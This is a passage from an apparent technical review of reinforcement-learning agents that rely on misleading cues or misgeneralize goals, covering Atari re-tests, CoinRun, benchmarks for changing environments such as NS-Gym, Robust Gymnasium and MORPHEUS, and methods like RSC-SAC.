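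But a PPO agent that trained on the safe version from the start also scored 0, while people averaged 12,200. PPO never reached the points during training, so it could not learn to earn them. This is a failure of exploration, and it would have happened even if the agent had never learned a misleading cue. Training a new agent on the changed game is therefore a useful control. In Pong, a new agent does learn to play the changed game.

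### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. The computer opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height.

HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version breaks this correlation. After the opponent returns the ball, its paddle stays still until the agent hits the ball back. The ball remains visible, and returning it should be no harder than before. But in Delfosse and colleagues' test, the average score of PPO trained on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6. PPO trained on the lazy enemy version scored 18.1, so PPO can learn the changed game. Agents trained on the original game also fail to catch the ball when researchers hide the opponent.

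*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported this weakness. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball often reached 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. The same agents did no better than random play against an opponent that tracked the ball only when it was approaching.

Importance maps, another name for the saliency maps used on the Sonic agents, did not reveal the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sound policy would also use, since a good player watches the opponent to aim past it. The maps show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's choice, but not how.

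Suppose an agent estimates the ball's height as 30% of the ball's observed height plus 70% of the height of the opponent's paddle. Both objects influence its choice, so a saliency map would highlight both. When the ball and the paddle are at the same height, the estimate is correct. If the ball is at 80 and the opponent has stopped at 20, the estimate is 38, and the agent misses the ball.

The failures are strong evidence that agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but some of the drop could come from unfamiliarity, because the agents had never seen pictures with a stationary or invisible opponent. A more direct test would put the opponent's paddle at various wrong heights and measure whether the agent's paddle follows it. IMPALA's small drop, from 9 to 6, shows that training from pixels doesn't always produce this dependence. Blüml and colleagues suggest several reasons, including IMPALA's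 more varied data and smoother policy updates, but did not test them separately.

### Changing only what the agent sees

Visual-distraction tests check for observational overfitting by changing the background, colours or other details of the picture but not the rules of the game. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, all five algorithms lost more than 95% of their score in River Raid when the game had a new colour scheme. Removing the mountains from StarGunner lowered i-DQN's score by 82% but did not hurt IMPALA's. The effect also depends on which object changes. PPO played Breakout as well as before when all the blocks were red, but its score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball were red.

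These results are clearer evidence of lost skill than of a wrong goal, because an agent that cannot recognize the ball will miss it whatever goal it has learned. Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes barely affected agents that receive a list of objects and their positions. Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance for these agents, so better vision alone would not prevent such failures.

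The most recent re-test, *JAXtari*, covers a wider range of changes. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as code that researchers can edit directly, which allows changes that HackAtari cannot make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of the original games and tested it without retraining on visual and gameplay variations. Performance mostly fell and rarely improved.

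PPO dates from 2017, so this result adds more evidence about new environment changes than about new kinds of agent. The 2025 study included a recent algorithm, i-DQN, whose Pong score fell from 19 to −18 against the lazy enemy.

### Whether the human comparison is fair

Blüml and colleagues recruited ordinary people online for 15 of the games. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that Ms. Pac-Man players may have been tired or may have learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze.

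The order of play favoured the human players. They played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning while they played it, whereas the agents could not. A second group that played only the original game would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

The measure of change also makes the contrast between people and agents look larger than the difference in their skill. It divides the change in score by how far the player was above random play in the original game. In Delfosse and colleagues' smaller study, the people were beginners, who scored −13.7 in ordinary Pong and −12.2 against the lazy enemy. PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, so it played the changed game about as well as they did. But if random play scores about −20 in both versions, the people improved by 24% and PPO declined by 79%.

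People also start with knowledge that the agents never had a chance to learn, for example that a red ball is still a ball and that a stationary car is safe to walk past. At 60 frames per second, the agents had the equivalent of about 926 hours of play, but all of it was in one game with the same colours and rules. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would have learned more from the same experience.

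It does show that most of the changed games are playable for someone who understands the original, and that a human-level score is not evidence of human-like understanding. Whatever its cause, this matters to anyone who wants to use an agent in changing conditions. But the 2025 paper's title is broader than its evidence supports, because the researchers trained their agents from scratch on single games and did not test agents with broad prior knowledge.

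Such knowledge is hard to supply. In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents the output of Swin, a large image model already trained on other pictures. In Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, these agents did worse than agents that learned to process the images from scratch. The researchers think Atari screens may be too different from the pictures Swin was trained on.

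### When training never shows which goal was meant

In the original CoinRun experiment, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level. Nothing in the agent's experience indicated which the designers wanted, and a person who saw only the same levels and rewards could not have been sure either. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal.

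This weakens both CoinRun and the maze where the cheese was always in the corner as evidence that training went wrong. It is a bigger problem for tests with no correct answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but nothing in its training made that choice wrong.

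Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this task. They concluded that the agents detected the object through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference.

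Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more consistent patterns. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape and, in most cases, then a second object. They then observed which object each agent chose in 276 pairs, where some objects had colours or shapes the agent had never seen. They used the choices in some pairs to score every object for each agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

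Agents usually favoured shape over colour, contrary to the 2022 maze result, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. When the reward does not determine which feature an agent follows, the network and its training history may therefore do so in a fairly predictable way. The test can measure these preferences but not errors, because it has no correct answer.

The objection is weaker when training does separate the cue from the goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, agents kept going to the corner even though the cheese was elsewhere in some training levels. The reward in those levels distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, but the levels were too rare for training to correct the agents' behaviour.

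In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents collected keys and earned a reward for each chest they opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. During training, they had seen that picking up a key earns nothing by itself, but they had never seen a useless key.

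The goal in Pong is clear, since an agent that loses by 15 points has failed under any reading of the reward it was trained on. Training may not make clear whether to follow the ball or the opponent's paddle, but the two separate whenever the agent scores, because the ball has then passed the opponent. These moments may not teach the agent much about where to put its own paddle, so the objection still applies, though less strongly than in CoinRun.

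The objection does apply to many of the colour tests, since an agent that has seen only one colour scheme has no evidence that colours are irrelevant. This explains the failure, but the agent is still unreliable. It needs either training cases that separate the cue from the goal or information from elsewhere, which need not include rewards. In *CoinRun*, one agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without being told which outcomes earned a reward, and the paper reports that it learned to pursue the coin.

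## Benchmarks that change the dynamics while the agent acts

Most tests in the previous section change the environment before the agent starts, then score a policy that can no longer learn. They show which cue the policy relies on, but not how an agent copes with a change while it is acting. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues object to treating AI systems as fixed, because features such as memory already let many of them change after deployment. To evaluate such a system, researchers have to follow its reward over time.

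### What average return hides

Suppose an environment has known breaks, and the best policy for each regime earns U per step. Researchers then use several measures besides return. Exact definitions differ between benchmarks, but the usual ones are:

- Adaptation speed is the number of steps after a break before the agent's reward reaches a fixed share of U, such as half. A lower number means faster adaptation.
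- Recovery time is the number of steps before the reward returns to the agent's own level from before the break.
- Forgetting is the agent's reward at the end of a regime minus its reward when the same regime comes back.
- Stability is how little the reward varies, for example its standard deviation.
- The gap to the upper bound is 1 − r/U, where r is the agent's reward at the end of a regime.

Suppose a taxi works through 100 days of school term, 100 days of holidays and another 100 days of term, and the best policy for each period earns 10 a day. A steady agent follows a compromise policy that earns 6 every day. A relearning agent starts with the best policy for term time. In the holidays it earns nothing for 60 days, 5 a day for the next 20 and 10 a day for the last 20. When term resumes, it earns nothing for 50 days and then 10 a day.

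| Measure | Steady agent | Relearning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Adaptation speed in the holidays | 0 days | 60 days |
| Recovery time in the holidays | 0 days | 80 days |
| Forgetting of term time | 0 | 10 per day |
| Standard deviation of daily reward | 0 | 4.7 |
| Gap at the end of each regime | 40% | 0% |

Dynamic regret doesn't distinguish the two agents either, since both earn 1,200 less than the best policy for each day would. But if each regime lasted 1,000 days and relearning took as long as before, the relearning agent would earn 28,800 per regime and the steady one 18,000. With 50-day regimes, the relearning agent would earn 500 and the steady one 900. The averages are equal only because of the regime length, so someone choosing between these agents needs to know how long regimes will last.

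The steady agent has a perfect recovery time and forgets nothing because it never learned anything specific to either regime. Recovery time and forgetting both compare an agent with its own past, so a mediocre agent can do well on them, and they need to be read together with the gap.

Small differences in definition also matter. If adaptation speed uses the average reward since the break instead of the daily reward, the relearning agent doesn't reach half of U within the holidays. It would need 140 days, because the average still includes the 60 days without income.

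Averages over training runs can mislead, just as averages over time can. *AhaBench* (2026) has language-model agents run a simulated business for up to a year. One model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, finished with an average of +$495 over five runs. Three runs recovered from early losses, and the other two went bankrupt. The average describes none of them and obscures the risk of bankruptcy, which would matter greatly to an owner with only one business.

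Adaptation speed is also hard to average when some runs never adapt, because those runs have no adaptation time. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) tested standard Q-learning in a grid world that changed every 300 episodes. The agent learned during the first interval but failed to converge in any later one. The paper marks these failures with a dash. This is better than leaving them out, which would make an agent that adapts in 20 episodes in only two of ten runs look faster than one that always adapts in 100.

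When the same paper's method, MORPHIN, detects a change, it returns to fully random exploration and adjusts its learning rate. It converged after every change, and standard Q-learning needed 1.7 times as many steps overall. Standard Q-learning's exploration only declined, which is probably enough to explain why it did worse, as it has no neural network that could lose plasticity.

A rising score doesn't prove that an agent is learning from experience, since later tasks may be easier. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* controls for this by also running a copy of the system that resets after every task. The gain is the reward of the system that keeps its memory minus that of the copy that resets. If the system with memory improves from 0.40 to 0.70 over a series of tasks and the copy that resets improves from 0.40 to 0.65, memory accounts for only 0.05 of the final score.

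### NS-Gym

Until recently, each research group built its own changing environment, which made results hard to compare. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues, 2025) provides a common toolkit for changing the environments in Gymnasium, a widely used collection of reinforcement-learning tasks. A user picks a parameter, a scheduler that determines when it changes, and an update function that determines how. In CartPole, the parameters are gravity, the force of each push, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses ice while avoiding holes, the parameter is the probability that a step goes in the intended direction.

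The user also decides what to tell the agent about a change. The agent may be told nothing, only that a parameter has changed, or also the size of the change. This choice makes a large difference to an agent that plans ahead, because it needs a model of the environment. It plans with the original model unless it is told the size of the change, in which case it gets a model of the current conditions but not of how they will change later.

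Keplinger and colleagues compared six approaches:

- MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search) simulates many possible futures in its model and picks the action that does best.
- AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network, in this case one trained on the unchanged environment.
- DDQN is a variant of DQN. If the experiment informs it of the change, it gets 0.4 seconds to collect data and retrain.
- PA-MCTS takes a weighted average of the values from an old policy and from a new search. If the old policy values an action at 10 and the search at 4, a weight of 0.75 on the old policy gives 8.5.
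- ADA-MCTS learns the new dynamics while it acts, and explores cautiously.
- RATS plans for the worst change it considers possible.

In one test, the researchers changed the dynamics once, right after the agent's first step. On Frozen Lake, the probability of moving in the intended direction started at 0.7 and changed to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the scores below are success rates. PA-MCTS gives equal weight to the old policy and the search. The researchers tested ADA-MCTS only without information about the new dynamics, because it is designed to learn them.

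| Approach | 0.4, not told | 0.4, told | 0.6, not told | 0.6, told | 0.8, not told | 0.8, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| AlphaZero | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DDQN | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| PA-MCTS | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| ADA-MCTS | 0.67 | – | 0.56 | – | 0.49 | – |
| RATS | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

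The two cautious methods did best on the most slippery ice, where one wrong step can end the episode, but caution does not work in every environment. In Bridge, another grid world with holes, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole. When the probability dropped to 0.4 and RATS was not notified of the change, it averaged −0.98, so it fell in almost every time. AlphaZero did best on Bridge at 0.6 and 0.8. Plain MCTS did best on CartPole when the pole suddenly became 10 or 15 times heavier and the agent was not notified.

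Keplinger and colleagues conclude that detailed information generally improves performance, but their results for the single change give little support to this. The full results allow 75 comparisons between an informed agent and the same agent without the information in the same setting. The informed agent had the higher average in 34 and the lower average in 37, with four ties. Many of the differences are small compared with the margins of error. Two PA-MCTS results for different settings on the Cliff Walking task have the same average of −477.50, so one may be a copying error.

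Information did help in some cases, raising RATS from −0.98 to 0.34 on Bridge and improving most agents' results on CartPole. In a second CartPole test, where the pole got heavier at every step, PA-MCTS with a weight of 0.25 on the old policy averaged 1,392 points when given the current model and 109 when given the original one. In the equivalent test on Bridge, however, AlphaZero scored 0.60 when informed and 1.00 when not, and the paper doesn't explain why.

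DDQN's results suggest how information can hurt an agent's performance. On Frozen Lake, when the probability of moving as intended was 0.8, its success rate was 0.91 without a message and 0.53 with one. The ice had become less slippery, so the old policy still worked, and 0.4 seconds of retraining may have been just long enough to damage it. On Cliff Walking the old policy worked badly, and the same short retraining raised the score from −287 to −21 at the same probability.

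These experiments measure only part of what the toolkit allows. The dynamics change only once, after the first step, so the agent has almost no time under the old conditions and the experiments yield no recovery curve. Earlier conditions never return, so the experiments also cannot test forgetting. Of the six approaches, only ADA-MCTS learns the new dynamics by acting in them. For the other five, the experiments measure how well a policy or planner performs with an outdated model.

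### Robust-Gymnasium

Robust reinforcement learning aims for policies like the steady taxi agent's compromise. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such policies. It has more than 60 tasks in eleven groups, including walking robots, robot arms in a kitchen, artificial hands that turn a pen or an egg, and teams of agents that control one body.

The benchmark adds three kinds of disruptor to the usual exchange between agent and environment. An observation disruptor replaces the true state s and reward r with altered versions, an action disruptor changes the action a on its way to the environment, and an environment disruptor changes the dynamics or the reward function:

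s̃ = D_s(s), r̃ = D_r(r), ã = D_a(a)

The agent chooses its action from s̃ and learns from r̃, but the benchmark scores it by the environment's actual reward for s and ã. A faulty reward signal can therefore distort what the agent learns without inflating its score.

Separating the three disruptors is useful because an agent may be unable to distinguish them. Suppose a robot commands a speed of 1.0 and its sensor shows 0.8. If the sensor reads 20% too low, the robot should change nothing. If the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded speed, the robot should command 1.25. If the floor is slippery, it may be better to slow down. The reading is the same in all three cases, so a robot that has learned only one response will sometimes make things worse. In the benchmark, the researchers know which disruptor they switched on, so they can check whether the response fits.

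Disruptors can work in four modes. The first adds random noise, and the second lets an adversary choose the disturbance within set limits. The other two apply to the environment disruptor, which can alter the robot, such as by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, such as by adding wind. A disruptor in any mode can act at every step, once per episode or at other intervals.

An adversary is far more damaging than noise of the same size. Suppose something pushes a robot sideways by up to 0.1 at each of 100 steps, and the robot doesn't correct its course. If the pushes are uniformly random, they mostly cancel out, and the robot typically ends up about 0.6 off course. If an adversary pushes the full 0.1 in the same direction every time, the robot ends up 10 off course. Gu and colleagues also use a language model as the adversary. The model receives the current state, the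 reward and a description of the task, and returns a false state for the agent to act on.

Gu and colleagues tested current standard, robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms and report that they often fall short on the harder tasks, even when only one stage is disrupted. Most of these disruptions need not involve a changing environment in the sense used here. Noise that follows the same distribution at every step makes an environment harder to predict but leaves it stationary. A longer torso at test time is a structural break, but a frozen policy cannot adapt to it. Because robustness differs from adaptation, a high score on this benchmark is evidence of adaptation only if the agent keeps learning and the disruption changes while it acts.

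The benchmark also includes nine tasks with safety limits, for example on a robot's speed. These tasks test for unsafe behavior that can go undetected when only return is measured. Two robots may recover equally fast from a change in friction, even though one of them fell over ten times along the way.

### Which shortcuts a change can rule out

An agent can do well on a changing benchmark by learning when the benchmark changes. Suppose two regimes alternate every 1,000 steps. An agent that switches policy based only on the step count has a recovery time of zero and never forgets. If the changes then come at random times, its switches no longer match them, and it will use the wrong policy about half the time.

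This could easily happen in practice. In NS-Gym, every observation contains the number of steps since the episode began, and one of its schedulers is periodic. Someone who uses the two together gives a learning agent a timer much like the one in the corner of the Sonic screen.

Run and Ding's classification of changes is a practical guide to designing tests that block such shortcuts, because each kind of change makes a different shortcut fail.

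| Change in the test | Shortcut that stops working |
|---|---|
| Breaks at irregular times | Switching policy by the clock |
| Regimes in a new order | Predicting the next regime from the last one |
| New rewards, same dynamics | Repeating whatever earned reward before |
| New dynamics, same appearance | Recognising a regime by its colours or layout |
| New appearance, same dynamics and rewards | Treating everything unfamiliar as a new regime |
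| Slow drift | Waiting for a sudden fall in reward |
| No change | Exploring or resetting at regular intervals |

The last row is easy to overlook. If every test includes a change, an agent that restarts on a fixed schedule appears to adapt quickly. Only a stretch without change shows how much its unnecessary restarts hurt performance.

A test also needs to vary several factors independently. If new dynamics always come with a new background colour, an agent can identify the dynamics by colour alone, and it will pass until a familiar colour appears with unfamiliar dynamics. Pairing every colour with every kind of dynamics rules this out. With four of each, this means 16 combinations instead of four.

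*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to office software. In a real company, nobody can list all the rules that connect its records or control when they change. The researchers therefore wrote 25 hidden rules into a live system for handling service requests, and tested agents with 600 actions across four versions of these rules. Because an agent can intervene by editing a record and observing what else changes, it doesn't have to rely on correlations among existing records.

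In the first version, the 25 rules form four chains in which one rule triggers the next. If a high priority triggers an assignment to a senior team, and that assignment triggers a shorter deadline, an agent can learn a shortcut and predict the deadline from the priority alone. The shortcut fails when the rule that assigns the team changes, even though the rule that sets the deadline stays the same. An agent that had learned each link separately would have to correct only the assignment rule.

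### When nothing resets

Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks start a new episode after a failure, a fresh start that a real business or robot wouldn't get. Suppose a company has 100 in reserve, and its agent takes 12 days to adapt to a change, losing 10 a day until it does. In a benchmark that resets each day, the agent recovers after 12 days and loses 120. Without resets, the company goes bankrupt on day 10, before the agent has adapted. The two tests would rank a slow, thorough learner and a quick, careless one differently.

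Two papers in continual reinforcement learning, which studies agents that never stop learning, criticise how the field introduces change into its experiments. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2026) notes that researchers often simulate change by modifying environments designed for episodes, and proposes the online game Agar.io as an alternative. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong et al., 2026) notes that most experiments study loss of plasticity and are one-offs that add a hidden change to a classic, fully visible task. It argues that good performance should instead require continual exploration of a large world that the agent only partly sees.

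Several new benchmarks for language-model agents simulate a business that runs without resets. *CEO-Bench* (2026) combines gradual drift with delayed effects. Economic booms and downturns change what customers are willing to pay, and one customer's bad experience can damage the company's reputation among similar customers and eventually reduce demand. Negotiations take a random number of days, so an agent loses both by waiting too long and by overreacting to a single reply. The underlying rules of cause and effect stay the same, so an agent can in principle learn them.

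When consequences are delayed, it is hard to tell whether a business agent failed because it didn't notice a problem or because it noticed and did nothing. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) separates these cases in six simulated wholesalers of perishable goods, where neglected customers leave and suppliers get worse over time. The researchers check whether the agent wrote down the right diagnosis and whether it then acted on it. They also replay the simulation to see what a missed action would have changed.

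After training on experience from this environment, an agent kept its commitments to customers more consistently in a business it had not seen, and had fewer quarters with severe losses. It was unclear whether it also earned more profit. It still made purchasing and cash-management mistakes, which made keeping its commitments expensive. An evaluation would need to measure both profit and kept commitments to show the improvement and what it cost.

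All six wholesalers follow the same simulated workflow, and the researchers selected delayed effects that measurably affected profit. This makes the benchmark good at revealing failures to plan ahead, but it can't measure how common they are in real companies.

### MORPHEUS

MORPHEUS, a platform that Skyfall AI released in 2026, combines most of these features for reinforcement-learning agents. It simulates a business that never resets, so a bad decision affects everything that follows. One mechanism inserts failures, such as missing data, between the steps of an operation at a rate of 5%, 8%, 15% or 30%. Another changes the failure rate and demand at set times without telling the agent. These changes don't coincide with the agent's training updates, so the agent can't use the updates to predict when a change will happen.

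Skyfall AI first trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to imitate recorded runs by a stronger model, because learning such a large set of actions by trial and error alone would have been impractical. Starting from this trained model, it compared plain PPO with three additions to PPO. HER (hindsight experience replay) treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) protects the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. LCM (latent context model) is meant to infer the current regime from recent experience.

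The first task is to allocate resources as conditions drift, and the second is to schedule work whose effects appear late. For example, the agent learns whether an order arrived complete and on time only days after dispatching it. Skyfall AI reports results from two simulated businesses, one handling outgoing goods and the other incoming goods.

| Task | Best reward | Best adaptation |
|---|---|---|
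| Resources, outgoing goods | EWC | LCM |
| Scheduling, outgoing goods | HER | EWC |
| Scheduling, incoming goods | HER | LCM |

No method led in all three comparisons, and in each one the method with the best reward was different from the one that adapted best. EWC had the best reward in the first row and the lowest in the third. The second and third rows both have delayed effects, but LCM had no advantage in the second and adapted best in the third, so delayed effects alone don't explain its result in the second. Three comparisons of four methods are too few to establish what each is good at.

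PPO and HER reportedly adapted to the first configuration of demand and failures but seldom to later ones, much like the Q-learning agent that learned only in its first 300 episodes. Loss of plasticity or faded exploration could explain this. The environment also never resets, so an agent that has built up unpaid bills or a backlog of orders starts the next configuration in a worse position, and may earn little there even if it learns as well as before. To separate these causes, researchers could give a newly initialised agent the same backlog, or run the configurations in a different order.

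The upper bound needs caution as well. With the default weights, the reward is

0.5 × (−total severity of failures) + 0.25 × (1 − actual cost / planned cost) + 0.25 × (share of capacity used)

The cost term is limited to between −1 and 1, and by this formula it reaches 1 only if the work costs nothing. Skyfall AI sets the upper bound on what a business can earn at 0.50, which assumes no failures, minimum cost and full use of capacity. A business that has no failures, stays exactly on budget and uses its full capacity earns 0.25.

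That equals the threshold for adaptation speed, which is half of the bound, so an agent that runs the business flawlessly and on budget would only just count as having adapted. Failures make the threshold even harder to reach. If each of the ten steps in an operation independently has an 8% chance of failure, only 43% of operations finish without one. At 30%, only 3% do. An agent may therefore adapt as well as possible to a configuration with many failures and still never reach the threshold.

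PPO reached the threshold at first, so it is attainable in at least some configurations. But the reported gaps to the upper bound, which average close to 1.0 for every method, are hard to interpret. If they are fractions of the bound, the agents earned almost nothing. How much more they could have earned depends on the best reward possible when failures occur, and the bound doesn't account for failures. A better reference would be a separate agent trained at length on each configuration.

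### Testing on historical breaks

In a simulation, someone has to think of each change in advance. Financial markets go through real changes, such as crashes and sudden shifts in interest rates, and researchers can test a trading agent on them by replaying recorded prices as if they were live. This avoids the concern that the agent has learned the quirks of a simulator.

But a market has only one price history, with few large breaks in it. Suppose a history contains four breaks, and an adaptive agent has an even chance of beating a fixed one after each break by luck alone. The adaptive agent will win all four times with probability 1/16. If researchers try 20 versions of it and the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one version wins all four times. Versions tested on the same prices tend to succeed and fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but reporting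 only the best version still overstates the evidence.

Recording prices every minute doesn't solve this, because it gives millions of observations but still only four breaks, and each break gives only one value for recovery time. A simulator, unlike historical prices, can repeat the same crash a hundred times with different random events, or leave it out to see what the agent would have done otherwise. Recorded prices also don't respond to the agent's trades, which matters if those trades are large enough to move the market.

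Researchers also know when the breaks happened, and can unintentionally choose a window length or detection threshold that suits those dates. A fairer test would fix every setting using data from before the first break and report the result after each break separately. The results would still be weak evidence of performance after the next break, which may be unlike any in the historical data.

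## Methods that remove the dependence on false correlations

If agents fail because they rely on correlations that later break, a method that removes this reliance should help more when a correlation breaks than under other kinds of change. Testing such a method therefore also tests the explanation, but only if the gains come from the mechanism its designers describe, which is doubtful for some of the methods below.

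### Varied training

In domain randomisation, the designer trains an agent in many simulated versions of an environment and draws properties such as friction, mass and colour at random for each version. A policy that works in all of them is more likely to work in a real environment that doesn't exactly match any of the simulations. But this removes the agent's dependence on a false correlation only if the random draws break that correlation.

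In the lamp example, randomising the colour of the room and the size of the machine would not affect the shortcut, because the lamp would still be right 95% of the time. If the designer randomised the lamp's wiring enough to bring its average accuracy over all training versions below the sensor's 80%, an agent without memory would earn more by following the sensor. However, it would then earn 0.80 instead of 0.95 wherever the lamp works.

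Varying each factor over a wide range does not by itself remove correlations between factors. A driving simulator might vary brightness from midnight to noon and traffic from empty to jammed, but set both from the same simulated clock. Training then includes every brightness and every amount of traffic, but never a dark, jammed road. Setting the two independently would fix this. Some correlations are real, though, such as the one between a car's speed and how fast its wheels turn, and removing them would train the agent on impossible situations. The designer therefore has to know which correlations might not hold when the environment changes.

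### General and structured uncertainty

Robust training replaces the average over random versions with the worst case. It looks for the policy that solves

max over π of min over P in U of the return of π under P

where U, the uncertainty set, contains all the dynamics the designer wants to prepare for. In the usual general set, P(·|s,a) may be any distribution within a distance σ of the training one, separately for every state and action. The structured set of Ding and colleagues allows changes only in the distribution of the hidden confounder.

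In the driving example, a general set large enough to include the festival nights also includes a world where daytime traffic is light 90% of the time. No mixture of the three conditions (ordinary days, ordinary nights and festival nights) can produce that, because daytime traffic is heavy 80% of the time. The general set also allows a different worst case for each action, such as heavy traffic if the car accelerates and an empty road if it brakes. The structured set doesn't allow this, because the confounder's distribution doesn't depend on the action.

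The difference grows with the number of features. With ten yes-or-no features, the next state has 1,024 possible values, so a general set has 1,023 free probabilities for each state and action. The structured set still has only two free numbers at each step, the shares of two of the three conditions.

### Swapping one feature at a time

An agent doesn't observe the confounder, so it cannot compute the structured set directly. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues, RSC-SAC, approximates it by altering recorded states. It picks one feature of a state at random and replaces its value with one from another recorded state. It chooses the state for which the following ratio is largest:

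(difference in the chosen feature)² / (sum of squared differences in all other features)

Suppose the current state has brightness 0.9 and traffic 0.8, and the algorithm picks brightness as the variable to change. It scores other states by dividing the squared difference in brightness by the squared difference in traffic. A state with brightness 0.1 and traffic 0.2 scores 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. One with brightness 0.3 and traffic 0.7 scores 0.36/0.01, or 36, so the algorithm copies its brightness into the current state. The altered state, with brightness 0.3 and traffic 0.8, is a dark road with heavy traffic.

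Since this situation did not occur, the algorithm also trains a model to predict the next state and reward. A penalty makes the model use as few inputs as possible for each prediction. The algorithm then trains SAC on a mixture of real and altered data.

All scores in the table except those in the last column were measured after the correlation broke. A score of 1.00 equals what SAC earned in training conditions. For each task, the fourth column shows the highest score among six other methods, which include robust training with random noise and with an adversary.

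| Task | What the correlation linked | SAC | Best of six other methods | RSC-SAC | RSC-SAC in training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Needed and unneeded features | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| CarType | Needed and unneeded features | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Needed and unneeded features | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Wipe | Needed and unneeded features | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
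| Behavior | Two needed features | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Two needed features | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Two needed features | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Door | Two needed features | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

Training on data without the broken correlations recovered most of the reward, which is good evidence that those correlations caused most of SAC's losses. Training for general robustness with random noise was not an adequate substitute. On Crossing, its two versions scored 0.47 and 0.60, below ordinary SAC.

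Another comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers penalized SAC for using many inputs, it became more robust to correlations involving an unneeded feature. The penalty did not help when the correlation linked two needed features, because the agent has to use both. All parts of RSC-SAC also contributed to its performance. On Behavior, its score fell from 1.02 to 0.51 without the causal graph that limits the model's inputs, and to 0.41 without the model.

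RSC-SAC did not protect against every change. With large random noise on Lift, it scored 0.44 and SAC scored 0.46, although it did better than SAC when the noise was a tenth as large (0.94 against 0.77). The results also depended on how much of the data was altered. Altering between 20% and 70% worked well, altering 1% gave no protection, and with more than 80% altered, the policy failed even in training conditions.

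Despite its name, RSC-SAC trains on an average over altered data rather than searching for a worst case. It is therefore closer to domain randomisation applied to one feature at a time, and the theorem about structured sets does not guarantee its performance. It also needs the state to be a short list of meaningful features that it can swap separately. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a swap sometimes breaks a real causal link, as it would if it changed speed but not wheel rotation. They designed both the algorithm and the eight tests around the same kind of change.

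### Learning a causal model

If an agent knew which variables influence which, it could ignore a misleading cue without being told to. Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025), in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, tried this in an environment with two state variables. They motivate it with a lever that opens a door and a light that comes on when the door is open. Opening the door earns the reward, and the light only indicates that it is open. In the experiment, X plays the role of the door and Z that of the light:

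X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t) + noise

Z_{t+1} = X_{t+1} + noise

R_t = 0.1 − 0.1 X_t² + noise

The agent's action A changes X, and the reward is highest when X is zero. Over an episode of 200 steps, the highest possible average return is 20.

The experiments compared three agents. SAC learned directly from experience. MBPO (model-based policy optimization) also learned a model that predicts the next state and reward from all available variables, and trained SAC mostly on simulated experience from that model. The proposed method, C-MBPO, first used statistical tests to work out which variables influence which, then predicted each variable only from its causes.

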